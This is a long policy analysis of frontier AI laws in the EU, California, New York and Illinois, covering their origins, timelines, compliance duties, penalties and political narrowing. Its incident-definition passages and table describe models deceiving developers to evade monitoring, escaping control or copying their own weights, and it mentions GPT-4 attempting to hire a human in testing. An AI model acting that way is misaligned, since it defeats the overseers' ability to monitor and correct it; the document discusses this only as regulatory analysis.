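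ChatGPT's launch in 2022 was sudden and visible, and it made an obscure problem familiar to every legislator, though it does not fit the definition of a focusing event because it had caused no disaster. It led to a chapter on models in the EU's pending AI bill, much as the elixir deaths in 1937 led to the new-drug section of a bill pending in Congress. The launch probably made the chapter stricter and more detailed, but the member states might have regulated these models anyway, because the diplomats had taken up general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed.

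### Warnings and test results in California

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing paper from that April, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), relies largely on experts' statements. It cites the 23 principles that AI researchers drew up in 2017 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and which California's legislature endorsed the next year. It also quotes the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the one-sentence statement on extinction, and a think tank's view that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". A later paper on the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection refers to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human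 extinction".

Wiener was more specific than the letters. He said safety tests suggested that existing models lacked hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that much larger models might have them.

Regret about social media seems to have made some legislators less willing to wait. Fortune (2024) reports Wiener's remark that California had repeatedly filled the void left by Congress, which had passed little on data privacy or social media. In The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, Julia Powles of the University of California, Los Angeles, says policymakers feel they "missed a trick with social media". This is one academic's impression, but it fits what they did. Such regret can explain why legislators acted early, but they could not learn from it what a dangerous model would do.

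According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 he asked for rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and appointed a working group to provide that analysis. The companies' own test results then became more worrying, and Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the group's report, list several from the first half of 2025. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for assisting cyberattacks. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists.

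*Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's paper on SB 53, describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within an hour, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and methods for making them. Making a virus takes much more than instructions, and the committee classed biological attack as one of the "less-established risks", separate from the deepfakes and bias that had already affected people.

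The working group strongly influenced SB 53. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025. At first, the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July, a few weeks after the group had reported, Wiener added the duties to disclose safety practices. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the final law adopts key elements of the group's report, and the statute's opening findings, which AGORA reproduces, refer to the group.

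Companies had also made an early law easier to pass by already doing much of what it requires. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as a way to make the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding. CSIS finds that modest state bills reflecting industry practice have passed, while the most demanding have failed. Even for SB 1047, Wiener had rejected proposals to require companies to get a licence before training, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

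The two California bills offer a small test of why legislators hesitate to regulate. If lack of evidence had been the main obstacle, the law should have become stricter as the evidence grew. When SB 53 was signed, exactly a year after the veto, the evidence of danger was stronger, but SB 53 was weaker than the vetoed bill. This suggests that industry opposition and fear of losing companies to other states mattered at least as much as lack of evidence. However, this is only one case, and Newsom could reasonably have thought that laboratory results justified a duty to disclose but not a power to stop a release.

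### What the California Report took from other industries

The working group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took no position on any bill. It used history to answer the objection that policymakers should wait for observed harm. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged risks on both sides, citing an international panel's view that early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting might make a danger impossible to reduce.

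The first case is the internet. A 1976 article counted 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and proposed ways to make systems more secure. But engineers had designed the network for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but did not fix the weaknesses he had exposed, and by the time the internet became commercial they were hard to remove, an example of the entrenchment Collingridge described.

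In the tobacco and oil industries, companies held evidence of harm that they publicly disputed. Researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, yet the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet. Cigarette makers had confirmed the danger in their own research while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on it. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should require disclosure and have outsiders check it. They also treat the oil companies' forecasts as proof that modelling can provide good evidence before the harm is visible. They say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

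The report also describes rules that worked. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. Seat belts now save more than 8,900 lives a year, though in 1984, 65 per cent of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Pesticide rules and building codes likewise did not stop farmers and builders from doing their work.

None of these successes is a clear case of a rule that came before harm. People were dying on the roads before 1968, and building codes improved through "significant trial and error", according to the report. The history is therefore better evidence that late rules allow harm than that legislators can write good rules early. The European directive on modified organisms would have been a more direct precedent. The report's recommendations still fit its evidence, since whistleblower protection, incident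 reports and public disclosure all produce information that a later, stricter law could use.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The Future of Privacy Forum traces the act to SB 1047, a California bill that failed. Illinois modelled its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on laws in both California and New York, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard.

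Because the states copied one another, their three laws are closer to one exception to the historical pattern than to three independent ones. The sponsors were also impatient with Congress. "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act," said Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state senate.

By 2026 supporters were also pointing to actual events. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, denied that the harms were theoretical, citing what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting, an attack on a municipal water utility that had used AI, and Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public. The Mythos decision of April 2026 could have helped a frontier AI bill pass, but it did not give Illinois legislators the idea, because they were already considering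 such a bill by June 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The incidents may also have made it easier for Illinois to require yearly outside audits, which California and New York had not done. Disasters helped older safety bills in much the same way, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported this one and only five senators voted against it.

### The dates compared

In the table, the first serious harm is the earliest well-documented case of the kind of harm the rule addresses. Often a different case prompted legislators to act. For catastrophic risk, the warning is the 2022 experiment in which a drug-design system generated potential chemical weapons. Some of the other choices of warning are debatable.

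| Rule | What set it in motion | First credible warning | First serious harm | Enactment | First enforceable day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, chatbots | Death in Florida, February 2024 | 1976 | Early 2023 | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | Texas school case, October 2023 | None before the harm | Late 2017 | 19 May 2025 | 19 May 2025 (crime); 19 May 2026 (removal) |
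| EU nudification ban | Grok images, around New Year 2026 | June 2019 | By mid-2020 | July 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Commission's programme, 2019 | 1996 | From 2013 | June 2024 | December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2022 | None | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 (duties); 2 August 2026 (fines) |
| California SB 53 | Expert warnings and tests | 2022 | None | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
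| New York RAISE Act | SB 1047 | 2022 | None | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | California's and New York's laws | 2022 | None | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 (disclosure); 1 January 2028 (frameworks and audits) |

In the first four rows, the harm came before the law by about two and a half to eleven years. In the other four, no harm of the relevant grade had occurred by 5 December 2026, but two of those laws were not yet enforceable. If a catastrophe had happened that day, New York's law would have become enforceable 27 days later, and the Illinois rules on frameworks and audits 392 days later. Both would have passed the enactment test but failed the binding test.

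The American frontier AI laws came roughly three to four and a half years after the warning, about as fast as the NIH guidelines on gene-splicing. The comparison makes the laws look a little faster than they were, because it counts from a late warning.

### Late for some harms, early for others

People who call the AI Act late have a good case if they count injury to individuals. *Bias in Computer Systems*, by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, described in 1996 how computer systems could discriminate unfairly. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to select childcare-benefit claims for checking, and the system treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Over the years the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud, and many fell into debt. The software was only partly responsible. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January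 2021, 96 days before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Act's duties for systems that help decide on public benefits still do not apply, and they will become enforceable more than 14 years after the Dutch system began selecting claims.

If only mass casualties count as harm, the same Act came early, because its chapter on general-purpose models became law before any such model had contributed to a disaster.

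If near misses count, including those in laboratory tests, that chapter came more than a year late, because GPT-4 tried to hire a human in a test before OpenAI released the model in March 2023.

Critics also object that the frontier laws address harms that may never happen. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 because it dealt with "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring demonstrable ones such as discrimination and faked sexual images. Wiener called this "bad-faith whataboutism". The New Republic points out that California already had laws on deceptive election material, sexual deepfakes and discrimination in employment. This rebuts the complaint that the state had neglected present harms, but it doesn't establish whether a catastrophe is likely enough to justify a law.

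Legislators can judge whether SB 53 is worth its cost at a plausible level of risk. It costs little compared with the billion-dollar disasters it describes, so even a small chance of preventing one could justify it. It is harder for its defenders to show that it makes such a disaster any less likely.

Whether a rule counts as early or late can also depend on the grade of harm chosen, even for the same product. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI. SB 243 came too late for deaths like his. SB 53 applies to OpenAI and still counts as early, because its definition of catastrophic risk begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations would probably not meet that definition, so SB 53 could still count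 as early after total deaths had passed 50.

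## What the frontier AI laws require before a model is released

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue starts training a model on 1 February 2027. The training run takes 2 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). In June the company's researchers begin using the model in their own work, and on 1 October the company releases it to customers in the United States and Europe. By then the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and part of Illinois's SB 315 apply. These laws require the company to produce a lot of documentation, but none requires it to get permission before releasing the model.

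### Who has to comply

The compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP in the three states and 10^25 in the EU. If the run lasts 100 days at a steady rate, the model passes the EU threshold on the fifth day and the state threshold on the fiftieth. The company's duties under state law can start earlier, because the laws also cover a developer that has begun training and intends to use that much computation. The statutes leave a small gap, however, because they define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, an accident on the thirtieth day would not involve a frontier model.

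The heavier state duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York first defined the group by computing power and adopted California's revenue figure in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained the same model would still have to publish a basic report on release and notify the state of serious incidents. But all three laws impose civil penalties only on large developers, so the state could not fine the smaller company for ignoring those duties. The European duties do not depend on revenue.

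The states also share SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in share prices.

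The EU's equivalent, "systemic risk", is broader and vaguer. It covers significant effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it sets no minimum number of victims. A company could therefore have to address a danger in Europe that it could leave out of its American documents.

### Training

The first duty comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model's training will use more than 10^25 FLOP. For a planned run of this size, the notice is due at about the time training starts. The company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides.

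Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance some other way. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, a signatory must settle a safety framework, a written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. It must then send the framework to the Commission's AI Office and run lighter tests at set points during development.

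New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs of the regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, has almost the same rule. The statement covers only the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, so the rule resembles a licence but doesn't test whether the model is safe. A developer that fails to file in Illinois faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which the imaginary company earns every 16 seconds.

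California requires the company to publish a framework and follow it, but does not require notice that a training run has begun. According to the text AGORA reproduces, the framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The law does not prescribe what the company should do on each subject, so a company could cover the use of outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it thinks this appropriate. New York requires slightly more, since its developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects.

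### Four months of internal use

From June to October the company uses the model internally, perhaps to write code or run experiments, and the American laws require no public report. They do require the framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model will evade the company's oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so the first summary might arrive at the end of August, after three months of use.

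In California, the company may propose another reasonable schedule for the summaries, and the statute does not require the state to agree. In New York and Illinois, a different schedule needs the agreement of the state's office or agency. The summaries are confidential in all three states and cover only the assessments the company has chosen to make.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and tell them each month what the company has done about their report. An engineer outside the safety team has less protection under this law, although California's general whistleblower statute still applies.

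The line between internal use and release is not always clear. Under the state laws, giving outsiders access to the model mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. But if the company let ten banks use the model in August to look for flaws in their own software, that would probably count, and the duties that come with release would start then.

The European position is less clear. Most duties under the AI Act begin when a company places a model on the European market. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, says that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Under the Code, risk assessment is continuous from training onwards, so a signatory should already be testing its model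 in June. A non-signatory could argue that it owed the AI Office little beyond the first notification until October.

These months matter because a model can evade its developer's control, or a thief can steal its weights, before release. If the company never released the model, it would never have to produce the report due on release, which is the most informative document the American laws require.

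### The day of release

The laws of California and New York require the company to publish a transparency report by 1 October. The report must list the model's languages, its intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Because the company is a large developer, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It may put all this in the model card it would probably have published anyway, and it may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

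The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the company can publish it at the same time as the model. If it does, outsiders see the report too late to influence the decision to release, though they can still criticise it. The company can respond to criticism by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, unless it has published the weights.

Illinois adds little on that date. Its text sets no separate start date for the transparency report, but the risk summaries depend on a framework that is not required until 1 January 2028, three months after the hypothetical release.

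The EU requires more. A signatory to the Code must give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The report is normally due by the day of release, though the company can send an interim version and finish it up to 15 business days later. Independent external testers must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified testers and found none. A signatory also promises not to proceed with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. This promise is the nearest thing in the four regimes to a safety standard for release, but the company writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them.

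### The Illinois audits

The Illinois law is the first in any state to require yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California legislators had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. From January 2028, the imaginary company must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and it may not make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and make no copies.

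The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and disclosure, describes any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit provides the verification that Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticised SB 53 for lacking.

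But the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework. A company that skipped a promised test for help with biological weapons would fail, while one that had promised very little could pass with a dangerous model. Auditors are also new to this work. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the law's accountability real but modest, says that auditors need better methods, and urges other states to set standards for what a framework must contain.

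### Whether anyone could stop the release

No American state could use these laws to block a model's release because the model was dangerous. Under SB 53, the Attorney General's only remedy against a developer is a lawsuit for a civil penalty. The omission of injunctions looks deliberate, because the same act lets a court issue one to protect a whistleblower. New York and Illinois also rely on penalties. They forbid unregistered developers to operate, but a company can register by filing a form and making a payment. The state laws leave other legal remedies in place, so a prosecutor might still ask a court to stop a release under another law.

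The Commission has more power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the developer to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model would normally follow an evaluation and a discussion with the company, which takes time. The Commission may not be able to act before a model's first release, because the Act mostly regulates companies that have already placed a model on the market. Any order would also apply only in the EU, so the company could keep selling the model in America.

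The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or ordered a model off the market in its first four months with these powers. That is too soon to conclude that it won't. An investigation begun in August could easily still be under way, and the Commission may get what it wants through private requests.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
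| Revenue for the main duties | No minimum | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (filing); 1 January 2028 (frameworks, audits) |
| Outside check | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions (Code) | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, by type (Code) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
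| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | Yes, after release; unclear before | No | No | No |

New York's date comes from the codified act on the state legislature's website. Governor Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that gave it its current form on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

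The penalties are small for a company of this size. It takes in about $5.5 million a day, so California's maximum for one violation is less than five hours' revenue and New York's maximum for a repeat violation is about 13 hours'. The European maximum would be $60 million, or 11 days' revenue. A company that expected to lose customers by releasing a month late would do better to release on time and pay any of these fines. The amounts alone would not deter it, but it might still obey because a state can count several violations at once and a public finding of dishonesty could cost more than the fine.

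The American penalties can also encourage vague commitments, because a promise to hold back any model above a specified level of danger is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate measures". SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On one reading, a company could weaken its rule in September, release a previously barred model on 1 October and explain the change a few days later. The ban on false or misleading statements would limit this, because the transparency report must describe what the company did under its framework, but it would not prevent a company from weakening its rule openly.

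### What counts as a reportable incident

After release, and to some extent before it, the laws rely on developers to report what goes wrong. The three states recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
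- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, said in 2026 that three of the four require physical harm to have happened already. That is nearly right, except that property damage alone could also meet the second, though probably only if it exceeded a billion dollars.

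The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident has a different problem, which is that it was written with finished products in mind, such as medical devices. It covers a malfunction or other incident of an AI *system* that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A frontier model is a component that thousands of products may contain, and its developer may not know what happened in any of them. A model that has only run inside a laboratory may not yet be part of any product.

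The Code partly addresses this. It asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases where someone steals a model's weights or a model copies its own weights to another machine. Signatories have ten days to report deaths and two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure.

The next table applies these definitions to five invented events. The answers are interpretations of the texts, and a regulator might disagree with some of them.

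| Event | Three state laws | EU AI Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody has yet been hurt | No | Probably not | Yes |
| The model breaks into another company's network, causing $20 million in losses and no injuries | Probably not | Possibly, as harm to property | Probably |
| The model hides its actions from the developer's monitors during ordinary work | Yes, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | No | Not on that ground alone |
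| The model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | No | No | No |
| The model carries out an unsupervised cyberattack costing $2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows show a serious weakness in laws meant to act before harm. Stolen weights could give a hostile group a dangerous model for years, and the state should ideally know before the group uses it. Under the American definitions, the duty to report begins only when someone is injured. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but that makes no difference if a theft has injured no one. The incidents of 2026 made this a practical problem as well as a drafting one.

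A narrow definition helps developers, who can be fined for not reporting, know what to report. It also limits the number of reports, because a small state office could not read an account of every strange thing a model does. The laws provide other channels too, since SB 53 lets the public submit reports, and whistleblowers and the quarterly summaries can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone. But the public seldom knows what happens inside an AI lab, and the summaries may be months old. A duty to report stolen weights, or a model breaking into an outside network, would be specific enough to enforce and would produce few enough reports for the office to read.

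This weakness matters more because the main defence of SB 53 is that it produces information. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. They argue that SB 53 eases it by making companies disclose evidence that officials can check and future lawmakers can use. They also recommend that California make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. That recommendation is a significant concession, because the group is sympathetic to the law and one of its members now works for the state office that receives the reports. If the state receives reports mainly about disasters, it will get the law's best evidence too late to prevent the first one.

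### Is disclosure the right place to start?

John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, that compulsory transparency suits "a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track" and holds developers to their safety commitments. This is an answer to the pacing problem, because a statute that named particular tests or safeguards in 2025 might have been obsolete by 2026, whereas a duty to publish whatever tests a company currently uses can stay the same as the tests improve.

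Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* goes further and prefers disclosure to pre-release approval on principle. It notes that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour and praises SB 53 for leaving room to build rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". But if a risk counts as demonstrated only once it has hurt people, rules will still arrive after harm, even if the harm is better documented. The argument works only if test results and near misses also count as demonstrations, and the reporting rules leave out most near misses.

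The opposite view is that the laws leave companies as free to release a model as they were before. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that SB 53 aligns only partially or vaguely with ten principles of AI governance, and raises the question of whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies publish the facts and leaves buyers to judge, and calls this approach "buyer beware".

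Disclosure gives the least protection to people who are not customers. An investor who reads an alarming prospectus can decline to buy the shares, but someone who has never used a model can die in an epidemic it helped to cause, and reading the transparency report would not have let them avoid the danger. Disclosure protects outsiders only if somebody with power acts on it, such as a legislature, an insurer, a large customer or the company's own board. In the imaginary case, none of them is guaranteed a chance to read the report before 1 October.

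Bailey's argument about speed is a sound objection to a list of technical requirements, but he concludes too much from it. It doesn't apply to a general standard like SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which would have left the methods open and could have lasted as long as a duty to disclose. The European rules also leave the methods open, yet they require developers to reduce systemic risks and let the Commission restrict a model. A better objection to a general standard is that nobody yet knows how to tell a reasonable risk from an unreasonable one, so a court or an agency might decide badly. SB 53 also contains some fixed rules, such as a compute threshold that will become outdated, and it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

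The sceptics are right about the decision on 1 October, at least in the United States. The state laws leave the company free to release the model if it has made no firm promises. They can still affect the decision indirectly. A manager who knows that the results of a risk assessment will become public may order another month of work, and a safety team can tell its superiors that ignoring the framework would be illegal as well as unwise. These effects may be real, but they are strongest in companies that already take the risks seriously.

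Disclosure may also be a first step towards stronger regulation. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and says the state laws are influencing a possible federal one. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center says the Illinois audits add to the rules in California and New York, and finds the combination surprisingly close to the EU's AI Act. The similarity is greater in paperwork than in enforcement powers, because the states have added an auditor but have not given anyone the power to order a model off the market.

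### What developers have changed

So far, the laws have most clearly affected the documents developers publish. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework for complying with it. But Anthropic had voluntarily published a safety policy since 2023, and the other major developers had also been publishing theirs. For these companies, the law mainly adds consequences for stopping. It may have changed more at companies that published little, whose inconsistent reporting the legislature cited as a reason for the law.

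An early dispute tested whether the frameworks were binding. In February 2026, after OpenAI had put its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on sale, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the company had released it without safeguards its own framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI denied any violation and said the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was ambiguous. Because of SB 53, the dispute was about whether OpenAI had broken the law as well as whether it had acted in good faith. That legal risk gives developers a reason to write their frameworks more clearly, or to promise less in them.

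In Europe, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing commits them to tests and reports that the American laws do not require, but it does not show whether any of them has since changed or postponed a model because of the test results.

There is no clear case yet of a developer withholding a frontier model because one of these four laws required it. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public in April 2026, but SB 53 did not require it to, and the AI Office could not yet use its enforcement powers. A company's private reasons are hard to establish, and official records will help only a little. California's first summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. All three will be anonymous and aggregated, so they will show how many incidents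 developers reported but not whether the law changed any release.

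## How early rules are narrowed, delayed or overridden

The duties that developers now face survived long bargaining. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but neither governor accepted the ban. Rules that follow a disaster also lose provisions, as offshore drilling rules did, but a rule that comes before any harm has fewer people to defend it.

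The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group organises easily if each member has a lot at stake, while a large group seldom does if each member has only a little. James Q. Wilson applied this to regulation in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He argued that if a few firms bear the costs of a rule and the whole public shares its benefits, the rule usually needs a skilled advocate who can exploit a scandal or crisis.

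Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs five AI companies $10 million a year each and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The rule costs $50 million a year and is worth $100 million a year, so it ought to pass. But each company would save $10 million a year by blocking it, while each of 340 million Americans would gain only about 30 cents a year from it. The rule would also prevent a disaster only once in a thousand years on average, and nobody would know that it had.

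A rule is harder to oppose when its supporters can point to a victim. Senator Cruz could name Elliston Berry when he argued for the Take It Down Act, and a company that opposed him had to explain itself to her family. But a rule with a victim behind it can still lose provisions, as California's chatbot law, SB 243, lost its audit requirement even though a teenager's death had prompted the law. The theory predicts only that rules without identifiable victims will tend to lose more of their provisions.

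The industry's political spending partly fits the theory. In 2025 the political fund Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, announced more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. But Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation, so the companies are not united.

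### What California and New York removed

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. From 2026 the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year.

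The bill also applied to companies that rent out computing power. A provider had to identify any customer buying enough to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to do so, and be able to cut the customer off. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or imminent danger, the developer could owe a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained on $200 million of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $20 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

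Senator Wiener weakened the bill before it reached the governor. In August 2024, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, he dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and removed criminal penalties for lying to the state. The amended bill also would have barred the Attorney General from seeking penalties before a violation had caused harm or an imminent danger. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

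Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He warned that the bill might create a false sense of security and objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He thought it would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

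Newsom's written objections to SB 1047 cannot fully explain his veto, because most of them also apply to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold, does not account for where a model is deployed, and covers fewer developers. Newsom could argue that a poorly targeted duty to publish does less damage than a poorly targeted duty to withhold a product, but that argument is more about the burden on developers than the risk to the public.

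SB 53 never contained the shutdown requirement, the duties on computing providers or the standard for release. Legislators later dropped the July 2025 version's requirement for outside audits from 2030. In September they added a revenue threshold of $500 million, which exempted smaller developers from the main duties.

New York's RAISE Act was weakened more, because the legislature had passed a stronger bill. The June 2025 version banned any release that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it afterwards, as New York's governors often do, and the amendments replaced most of the text with language from SB 53. They removed the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90%, and postponed the effective date from March 2026, 90 days after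 she signed, to 1 January 2027.

A company can narrow a vague duty further by doing the minimum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory terms. He sees no realistic way for California to make xAI publish more.

Illinois shows that early rules do not always lose their strongest provisions. In 2026, a few months after New York cut back its law, Illinois legislators kept yearly outside audits in theirs. The incidents of that spring may have helped, but the audits may also place little burden on companies. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but it gives no agency explicit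 power to write such standards for AI. Bullock thinks the provisions are well designed and blames these problems on the state's limited capacity to run a complicated national programme.

### The European delay

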